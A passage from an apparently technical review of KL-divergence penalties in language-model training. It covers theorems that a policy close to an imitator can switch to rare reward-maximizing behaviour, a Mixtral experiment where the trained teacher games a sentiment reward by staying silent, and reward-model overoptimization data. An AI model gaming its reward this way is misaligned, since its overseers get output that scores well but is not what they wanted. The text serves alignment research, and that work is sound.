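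Samples from the imitator would rarely show the behaviour. With a Δ of 30 bits, the guaranteed probability is about one in a billion, while a policy that always shows it can be within 21 nats of the imitator. This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter (2025), who argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. The danger in Theorem 1 comes from adding an optimizer that searches for rare behaviour with a high reward.

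### Why more data barely helps

The bound does not include the amount of training data. More data can therefore help only by covering the simple events, so that any event yet to occur takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of a person's life with the simplest in the second month. Proposition 2 states that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

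The proof uses the arrival of a particular time step as the event. Some large numbers have very short descriptions. A power of two, for example, can be described by its exponent alone, and there is always one between any number and its double. After a billion steps, the next power of two is 2^30, and the number 30 takes 5 bits. After a billion billion steps, it is 2^60, and 60 takes 6 bits. Squaring the amount of data therefore adds about one bit, or 0.7 nats, to the penalty for waiting for this event and then maximizing reward.

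A clock reading is an artificial trigger, and a real network may have no basis for predicting that people will behave differently at step 2^30. Cohen and colleagues give the more ordinary parallel of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Other measures of distance may not help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Theorem 2 of the paper shows that if training maximizes reward within a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize expected reward. This holds even if the base policy is the trusted policy. With a limit of 1%, a policy could, 1% of the time, do something that people never do. A finite KL divergence from the trusted policy would rule this out.

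A χ² penalty could discourage the switch more strongly, because the argument behind Theorem 1 then caps the penalty at 2^Δ − 1, which grows exponentially with Δ instead of in proportion to it.

### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that had only been pretrained. The trained policy played a teacher in a written conversation. The unmodified model played the student and also served as the base policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the trained policy received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

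They first tried the usual penalty with a fixed coefficient. The policy either found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty hardly mattered, or never began to improve because the penalty was too strong. They then built a network that limits the total KL divergence over an episode, and gradually raised the limit during training to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three policies with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

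The 20-nat policies learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5, and short turns fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the episode. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, when silence was still unlikely under the base model. After a few empty turns, the base model predicted more of them, so staying silent added little more divergence. These policies also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. The 10-nat policies used nearly all of their allowed KL divergence moving towards silence, but did not fully reach it.

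GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the less optimized teacher in every pairing.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat policy | Base, 84.7% | Base, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat policy | Base, 88.7% | Base, 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat policy | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the policies on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, since behaviour can change completely even when the divergence per token is low.

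Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. That rate corresponds to 10 nats, so if they are right, the 10-nat policies are more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training text. They are judging plausibility and did not measure how often such conversations occur in the data.

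They state that the experiment does not confirm the whole theory. The result was bad but not catastrophic, and they consider both the base model and the training too weak to produce the failure described in the theorem. Silence is a simple behaviour that probably maximizes this reward, but its simplicity does not come from maximizing reward, so the experiment does not test the claim that reward-maximizing policies have short descriptions. They do claim to have shown that reinforcement learning can redirect an imitator to a simple behaviour its demonstrators would not show, with little KL divergence from the imitator.

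Even that has another possible explanation. Language models tend to continue any pattern in their text, so the base model may have given silence a high probability because it had been repeated, without weighing hypotheses as the theorem describes. The set-up also included no unprecedented event. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what a budget of 10 or 20 nats allows than about whether language models resemble ideal Bayesian imitators.

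### From the theorem to real training

Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of their negative results is that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic learning algorithm. But they argue that it formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about learning systems that become more careful and open-minded. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs.

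A rough resemblance between a real network and a Bayesian imitator would not be enough for the bound to apply, because the proof needs the imitator to give a specific family of hypotheses at least 2^(−Δ) of its weight, and a real network might give them far less. The reward-maximizing policy in the proof also runs a search that no existing system could perform. However, a non-Bayesian network can also give too much probability to things people never do, and Proposition 1 applies to any imitator. Pretraining data also includes text from people no developer would trust, so even a perfect imitation of it would include some of the behaviour the penalty is supposed to exclude.

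Another limitation is that Δ covers an agent's whole lifetime. If a chatbot starts afresh with every prompt and has a budget of 10 nats per response, only a program of up to about 14 bits fits. A program that includes a search procedure would be much longer in any ordinary programming language, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case, though simpler bad behaviour, such as the teacher's silence, can still fit.

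These limits are weaker for an agent that runs for a long time. An allowance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10,000 nats over a million tokens, enough for a program of about 1.8 kilobytes. A penalty with a fixed β has a similar weakness, because the agent is penalized for switching only once, while the extra reward keeps accumulating. With β = 0.1 and a Δ of 100 bits, the penalty for switching is at most 6.9 points of reward, so an agent that gains 0.01 points per step by switching makes up for it within about 700 steps. Resetting the reference policy during training would restart the count of nats from zero.

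In a forum thread about the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter compared the result to adversarial examples, small changes to an image that make a classifier fail. The commenter suggested requiring text to look normal at several scales, from single tokens to a high-level summary. A separate penalty on summaries would put more weight on changes of plan. But the KL divergence between two policies' summaries can never exceed the divergence between their full texts, so a policy 10 nats from the imitator in its text is at most 10 nats away in its summaries. The commenter noted that a penalty for diverging from the true demonstrators should work at every scale automatically, if anyone could compute it.

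### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with the more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it. Where these hypotheses disagree, the probabilities sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

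Suppose two hypotheses remain. One predicts that the demonstrator goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, and the other predicts an even split. The cautious imitator goes left 50% of the time, goes right 30%, and asks for help the other 20%. If either hypothesis gave "left" a probability of zero, the imitator would never go left on its own.

If the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same KL divergence of the demonstrator, which removes the gap in Proposition 1. To keep the true demonstrator among the hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − δ, α must be below δ times the demonstrator's prior weight.

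That condition is hard to meet because a full description of a person is very long, so its prior weight is tiny. A tiny α leaves a huge number of hypotheses under consideration, and any of them can trigger a request for help. The requests become rarer, since the sum over time of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but there could be a great many before they do.

Commenters on Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) debated how many requests would be needed. One gave a case in which the number is inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad, but called it preposterous as a description of the real world, arguing that early observations would quickly eliminate most wrong hypotheses. Another commenter sketched a method for which the number depends mainly on the ratio of the prior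 weight of malign hypotheses to that of the true one. The first commenter thought this ratio might be 2^100 or more.

Nobody has a practical version of this imitator to test. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to endorse using an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. In some situations, there may be no policy within the KL limit, so the agent must be able to stop and wait for a person.

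The cautious imitator would also limit what an agent can achieve. In the thread on the 2024 paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another answered that wherever we can extrapolate from past rewards, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Someone replied that rewards can be extrapolated further, since a person could sensibly reward a system for curing malaria even if it took steps no person would take. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection and expect their approach to allow "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

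Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the KL penalty and rely instead on a Bayesian agent treating outcomes it has never seen as possible. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, a large negative number. When a simple unprecedented event happens, the agent cannot rule out that such losses will follow, so its expected reward falls below a threshold and a trusted mentor takes over. They prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the event's complexity in bits and C is a constant, the agent never triggers the event before a mentor does. The agent is uncomputable and untested, and it avoids beneficial new events as well as harmful ones.

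Pessimism about the reward is easier to put into practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to be pessimistic and trains policies against it. Policies trained on the ordinary proxy reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained on the pessimistic reward did better without the penalty, even though this left them far from the base policy.

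## Proxy and true reward as KL grows in preference training

In published experiments, policies trained on learned reward models often move several nats from the base policy, well beyond the distances at which closeness alone guarantees anything. As the distance grows, the true reward tends to rise, level off and then fall. In the main experiment that measured this, a KL penalty changed how far along this curve training went but didn't increase the true reward at a given distance.

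### Best-of-n sampling and its KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It requires no training, and its KL divergence depends only on n if no two responses have the same score. To see this, let u be the share of the base policy's responses that score below a given response. Under the base policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n responses, its density is n · uⁿ⁻¹, so

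KL = ∫ n · uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n · uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This gives 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is only an upper bound when responses can tie. If the base policy gives the top-scoring response half the time, best-of-1,000 almost always gives it, but the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

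Best-of-n also can't make any response more than n times as likely, a protection that a KL ball lacks. With n = 1,000, a one-in-a-million exploit can appear in at most one response in a thousand. A KL ball of the corresponding radius, 5.91 nats, contains policies that use the exploit 48% of the time.

For example, on the earlier prompt with four responses, the base policy gives response D once in a thousand samples. The proxy scores D at 10, although its true reward is −5.

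| n | KL from base (nats) | Formula's bound | Probability of D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.595 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 1.26 |
| 26 | 1.98 | 2.30 | 2.6% | 1.76 |
| 224 | 2.73 | 4.42 | 20% | 0.595 |
| 1,000 | 4.56 | 5.91 | 63% | −2.43 |

The tilted policies for the same prompt never got a true reward above 0.658. Best-of-n does better because it uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter whether the proxy gives D a score of 10 or 3. But with enough samples, D is nearly always among them, and the true reward collapses under best-of-n too.

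### A reward model in place of people

Tracking the true reward through training would take a very large number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits the size of each update, and scored the results with the gold model. The prompts were the written instructions used for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

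They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two short formulas fit the average gold score, measured from the base policy's:

best-of-n: gold gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d · (a − b · ln d)

Each method has its own fitted constants a and b, which can also vary with the proxy. The square root of the KL divergence is a natural scale because, for small changes of policy, it grows in proportion to the change in reward. The terms with b describe the growing loss of true reward from the proxy's errors.

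Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to the base policy's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at 2.5 nats, which takes about 32 samples, the score would return to the base level at 10 nats, which takes about 60,000. Under the second formula, the score peaks at ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to the base level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

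The true reward therefore does not start to fall at one fixed number of nats. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, while b fell as the proxy grew. The formula then implies that with a larger proxy, the true reward peaks at a higher value and at a greater KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite.

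These are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

### Why the gold score falls

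Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would slow the rise of the true reward but not reverse it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

The gold model is also only a stand-in for human preferences. The experiment can detect the proxy's errors in imitating the gold model, but not the gold model's own errors about what people prefer. If a policy learns to produce text that both models overrate, its measured reward still goes up. The measured curves may therefore overstate the true reward.

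### KL divergence as a measure of optimization

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or decline. Best-of-n picks from responses that the base policy readily produces, while each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy left by the previous step. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

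Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how strongly different methods optimize. Some changes to a policy increase divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

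KL divergence was more informative within a single method. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both.

This regularity does not hold for every training objective. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied training that rewards varied outputs instead of penalizing distance from a base policy. KL divergence grew steadily without immediate collapse in Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, but the 2.8-billion model overoptimized severely at similar divergences. A KL budget that worked for one model may therefore not work for another.

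### A penalty that works like stopping early

Gao and colleagues also trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies with KL penalties of different strengths, using a proxy of the same size. At a given KL divergence, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalized ones but the same gold scores. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at a lower KL divergence.

Theory would predict the higher proxy score. The tilted policy has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence, so a penalty should discourage changes that add divergence without raising the proxy. But in this experiment, the additional proxy reward came entirely from the proxy's errors.

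A developer could therefore have obtained the same gold score by training without a penalty and stopping at the same KL divergence. The penalty would help against reward hacking only by keeping training short of the point where the true reward falls. Developers can't locate that point from the penalty or the proxy score, so they need some measurement of the true reward to set β, just as they would to decide when to stop. A penalty's practical advantage is that training can settle near a given KL divergence without anyone intervening.

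The finding comes from one pair of model sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Even in their runs without an explicit penalty, PPO discouraged each update from moving far from a recent policy, which also slowed drift from the base policy. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

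### How much optimization the data supports

A better-trained reward model should tolerate more optimization. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that above that, more data steadily improved the gold score. Using four times as much new data helped, but repeating the same data four times did not. They found no simple formula for the effect of data.

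Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and M comparisons provide the only information about the rewards. They prove that a policy with a KL budget of K nats can gain at most

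σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

A KL budget of K nats is enough to pick the best of about e^K responses, and the best of that many normal draws is about √(2K) standard deviations above average. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contains no evidence for preferring any others, so any KL budget beyond ln(1 + 2pM) has no further benefit.

With p = 1, the limit is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. With p = 0.001, the limit for 300,000 comparisons is only 6.4 nats. Nobody knows p for a real reward model, so the formula does not give an actual limit for one. It does imply that once data is plentiful, ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by only 2.3 nats.

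Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. However, the difference between √(ln M) and ln M, which explained 99.0%, was not statistically significant. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is stronger for the two larger proxies, at least when the labels contain no noise.

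The good fit supports the slow growth, but not necessarily the explanation for it. In the theoretical model, comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, whereas real reward models generalize. The theoretical model also doesn't predict overoptimization. The proxy in its proof is the average true reward given the data, so optimizing it can stop raising the true reward but can't lower it on average. The fall in the true reward must come from a reward model that misestimates the quality of its highest-scoring responses, given its data.

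Collecting new comparisons during training may help more than collecting them all at the start. Gao and colleagues consider k rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh data and each covering a distance of d/k. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the gold gain becomes

d · (a − b · ln d + b · ln k)

Under this formula, both the height of the peak and its distance d are k times as large. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, since the peak can't keep growing indefinitely. They derived the formula from their single-round results and did not test it.

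### The frontier between proxy reward and KL

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest average reward that any policy can reach at each KL divergence. The tilted policies reach this maximum. As an earlier section showed, their gain in proxy reward is β times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

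This result shows that the best possible gain does not always grow with √KL. The older square-root rule still holds when rewards are normally distributed under the base policy, because the exact formula then reduces to σ · √(2 · KL). Monteiro Paes and colleagues present the result as disproving the rule, which is right only if the rule is meant as a general law.

They also show how to estimate the frontier before any training. The gain in any reward from tilting towards the proxy equals

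Cov(reward, exp(proxy/β)/Z)

where the covariance is taken under the base policy. Developers can therefore sample responses from the base model, score them and compute the gain for each β. If they also have true rewards for the samples, the same formula estimates whether the tilted policy would be better or worse than the base policy. In the experiments, about 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of β needed more.

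Such a forecast cannot include responses that never appear in the samples. In the four-response example, 1,000 samples have a 37% chance of missing D. If they do, the forecast will show the true reward rising towards 2 as β falls.

The experiments compared the frontier with best-of-n, PPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the highest reward gains at a KL of up to 9.14 nats were as follows.

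| Method | Highest gain | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 77% |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 75% |

Best-of-n was close to the frontier at every KL divergence, on both this task and a summarization task. This is roughly as expected, because with normally distributed rewards, best-of-16 achieves 92% of the maximum gain for its KL divergence and best-of-1,000 achieves 94%.

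The comparison is less informative at high KL divergence because Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the limit from 10,000 samples per prompt. Reweighting them can produce a KL divergence of at most ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats. Near that value, the estimated limit is the reward of the best sample, which best-of-10,000 also selects. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could in principle find rarer responses with higher rewards.

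This frontier concerns the reward that training optimizes, and the experiments did not measure a separate true reward. A policy nearer the frontier can have a lower true reward, so reinforcement learning that falls short of the frontier doesn't necessarily give developers less of what they want. In the four-response example, best-of-26 and the tilted policy are both 1.98 nats from the base policy. The tilted policy has a higher average proxy reward (4.3, compared with 2.1 for best-of-26) but a lower average true reward (−1.3, compared with 1.76).

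### Averaging several reward models

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove a result about ensembles, in which the proxy is the average score of several reward models. Suppose someone trains n reward models independently, their scores are bounded, and their errors on every response would average to zero over many training runs. As n grows, the true reward of the policy tilted toward the proxy approaches that of a policy tilted toward the true reward, and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

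The assumption about errors matters most, because averaging removes mistakes that vary from one reward model to the next but not those they share. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may all favour long answers, as the summarization model of Stiennon and colleagues did, and an ensemble of any size would then do the same. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic biases to future work.

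The guarantee is also weak at small β. The bound on the gap includes a factor of up to exp(2B/β)/β, where every reward lies between −B and B. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is nearly 5 billion, so the bound would be useful only with an extremely large number of models. A much smaller ensemble may help in practice, but the theorem does not show that it will.

Shared errors can become large without anyone noticing if, for example, annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding a constant to the score of every refusal then changes none of the predicted preferences, so the training data can't determine the constant. If refusals score 1 point too high relative to helpful answers and β is 0.1, the odds of refusing under the tilted policy are about 22,000 times too high. Annotators would need to compare some refusals with helpful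 answers to expose the error.

### Reported budgets and the guarantee radius

The coefficients and divergences in the table come from experiments with learned rewards, not from the training of a released assistant. The coefficients are hard to compare because a given β is a weaker penalty when the rewards are larger.

| Experiment | KL coefficient β | KL divergence (nats) | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
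| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019, style | Adjusted to meet the target | Target of 6 or 10 | Response (24 tokens) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019, summaries | 0.03 or 0.1 | No set limit | Response |
| Gao and colleagues, 2022, assistant | 0 in most runs | Up to 10 for best-of-n | Response |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2024, dialogue | None, fixed limit instead | Limit of 10 or 20 | Episode (256 tokens) |
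| Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024, chatbot | 0.025 and 0.08 worked best | No set limit | Response |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 2026, safety | 0.001 to 0.05 | Compared up to 9.14 | Response |
| Aouad and colleagues, 2026, assistant | None for best-of-n | Up to 8.0 | Response |

Cohen and colleagues' limit and Ziegler and colleagues' target are both 10 nats, but the limit covers a much longer text, so it allows less than a tenth as much divergence per token.

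All the listed divergences are far larger than the radius at which a KL ball gives a useful guarantee. Keeping average true rewards within a tenth of their range requires a radius of 0.005 nats, and budgets of 6 to 20 nats are 1,200 to 4,000 times that. With a budget of 20 nats, a policy can always do something that the base policy does once in 485 million responses.

Knowing the proxy's correlation with the true reward extends the range, more so for best-of-n than for the tilted policy. The χ² divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which grows much more slowly with KL divergence than the χ² divergence of a tilted normal distribution. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees an improvement up to the following points.

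| Correlation under the base policy | Tilted policy | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 nats | 0.81 nats (n = 5) |
| 0.9 | 1.4 nats | 3.1 nats (n = 57) |
| 0.98 | 2.4 nats | 5.1 nats (n ≈ 460) |

Best-of-16 is therefore certain to help if the proxy's correlation with the true reward is above about 0.76, and for best-of-1,000 the threshold is about 0.99. It would be hard to show that the correlation is that high with labels as noisy as those of Stiennon and colleagues.

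## Reasoning training and the dropped penalty

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, usually with a verifiable reward, to make a model work through a problem at length before answering. Many developers now run it with a very weak KL penalty or none. The trained model may still end up fairly close to the base policy, but nothing in such a run limits the total distance.

### Which runs kept the penalty

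The best-known recipe is DeepSeek's, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model for 10,400 steps, with β = 0.001. Every 400 steps, it replaced the reference (the policy the penalty keeps the model close to) with the current policy. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Other developers soon dropped the penalty, as in *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, and *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) defends the penalty for very long training runs. DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), treats the penalty's strength as a setting to tune for each domain.

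| Report | Date | Penalty | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | β = 0.001, new reference every 400 steps | Balances exploration and stability over thousands of steps |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | None | Long reasoning can take the model far from its start, so the restriction is unnecessary |
| *Magistral* | June 2025 | None | The policy diverges substantially anyway, and a reference copy costs compute |
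| *Scaling Up RL* | July 2025 | Kept, with periodic new references | Stabilizes training and keeps outputs varied |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Varies by domain, weak or absent for mathematics | Better performance |

The reasons for dropping the penalty are performance and compute. If a model moves far from its starting point during training, restricting that distance may well hinder learning. But a model that moves that far no longer has the safeguard of staying close to the base policy. *DAPO* also replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check of the answer, which removes one of the penalty's original purposes, keeping outputs similar to the reward model's training text.

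Results are mixed for models that reason about images. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a penalty coefficient β of only 0.0001 prevented this. In *SpatialThinker* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model did best with a β of 0.01, and a χ² penalty with the same coefficient did worse than no penalty on several subtasks. *APO* (2025) found that dropping the penalty improved reasoning scores at most training steps but lowered scores on general benchmarks.

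Several papers from 2026 set β to zero. *AdvancedMathBench* did so for a model that checks proofs in responses of up to 64,000 tokens, *DeepTool* for a model that uses tools, and *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* in a small comparison of training methods. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not reported the KL coefficients, reference schedules or measured divergences of their flagship reasoning models, so the public record may not represent how frontier models are trained.

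### Long responses use up nats quickly

Divergence adds up over tokens, so a fixed limit on total divergence allows much less change per token in long responses. Suppose training changes each token's distribution by 0.01 nats, about as much as raising a token's probability from 50% to 57%. Over 10,000 tokens, that adds up to 100 nats. R1-Zero's responses could reach 32,768 tokens and later 65,536, which would be 328 and 655 nats at the same rate.

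A limit of 10 nats on a 32,768-token response would allow only 0.0003 nats per token, enough to raise a token's probability from 50% to about 51.2%. The same limit allowed about 0.4 nats per token in Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token continuations. A limit that is loose for short texts would therefore barely allow training to change the style of a long chain of reasoning.

A limit loose enough for long responses, however, excludes almost no behaviour. A policy within 100 nats of the base policy can do something in every response that the base policy does once in 10^43 responses. A policy 100 nats away may still behave well, since small changes of wording alone can add up to that distance.

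Response length also helps explain why the coefficients are so small. With the β of 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, a 100-nat divergence would cancel a gain of ten standard deviations in reward. With a β of 0.001, the same divergence would subtract 0.1 points from the reward, enough to cancel a gain of ten percentage points in accuracy under a pass/fail reward. *Through the Valley* (2025), which trained small models on responses of up to 8,192 tokens, used a β of 0.0001.

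Even an accurate estimate of the divergence becomes noisy over long responses. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) notes that the variance of a whole response's log-ratio grows with length and can overwhelm the training signal. If the tokens' log-ratios were independent and each token diverged by 0.01 nats, their sum over a 10,000-token response would have a standard deviation of about 14 nats.

*DeepSeek-R1* also argues that PPO's penalty may stop responses from growing, and R1-Zero improved partly by reasoning for longer. PPO normally subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, so a longer response accumulates a larger penalty. DeepSeek used GRPO, which it considers more practical than PPO because it needs less memory and computation. GRPO doesn't change the reward, but adds an estimate of the KL divergence directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. *Understanding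 R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) finds that GRPO has its own length bias, which may make incorrect responses progressively longer.

### Clipping limits each step

Most of these runs kept another restraint, clipping, which comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The model samples a batch of responses, and the update computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability under the policy that produced the batch. A token that the update would make more likely stops contributing once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a token that it would make less likely stops contributing once the ratio falls below 1 − ε.

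Clipping slows the policy's movement but doesn't keep it close to the base policy, because each new batch comes from the updated policy and the next change is measured from there. With ε = 0.2, a token whose probability rises by the full 20% in every update can go from one in a million to one half in 72 updates. *AdvancedMathBench* used an upper limit of 28%, which shortens this to 54 updates.

Some runs barely clip. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an ε of 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. Taken literally, this value allows a token to become 11 times as likely in one update, so six updates are enough to raise its probability from one in a million to one half. The lower limit would be −9, and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so clipping would not limit decreases.

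Clipping cannot keep a model close to its base policy over a whole run, because the clipped ratio does not involve that policy. It is still easy to confuse with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. *DeepTool*, for example, describes clipping as preventing excessive deviation from the reference policy, although it sets the penalty coefficient β to zero.

The name "KL penalty" can cause the same confusion. The 2017 PPO paper also tested a KL penalty, but measured divergence from the previous policy. It halved the penalty coefficient β when an update moved the policy much less than intended, and doubled it when an update moved the policy much more. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the current batch, in small tasks where the model trains from scratch. When the reward was rare and came only at the end of a response, GRPO collapsed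 without this penalty. That is good evidence that limiting each step stabilizes training, but it doesn't show whether staying near a pretrained model helps.

DeepSeek added two restraints in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. Training ignores a poorly scored response if the policy has changed too much since generating it. Training also limits the updated policy to the tokens that the top-p cut-off allowed during sampling, so it never reinforces tokens outside the cut-off. Both restraints compare the current policy with a recent one, so neither limits how far the policy can move in total.

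### What replacing the reference does

A reference reset sets the KL divergence back to zero without changing the model. Suppose training reaches the exact optimum for a reward r, the tilted policy, and the developers make this policy the new reference. After two rounds with the same β,

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(2r(y)/β)

so m rounds at β give the same policy as one round at β/m. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* analyses rounds of this kind, each starting from the optimum of the last.

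The earlier prompt with four responses shows how misleading the distance within one round can be. The proxy badly overrates a rare response, D, but a single round with β = 5 slightly improves the true reward. The table shows what happens if the developers replace the reference after each round.

| Round | KL from this round's reference (nats) | KL from the base policy (nats) | Average true reward |
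|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.98 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 3.63 | −2.68 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 5.96 | −4.42 |

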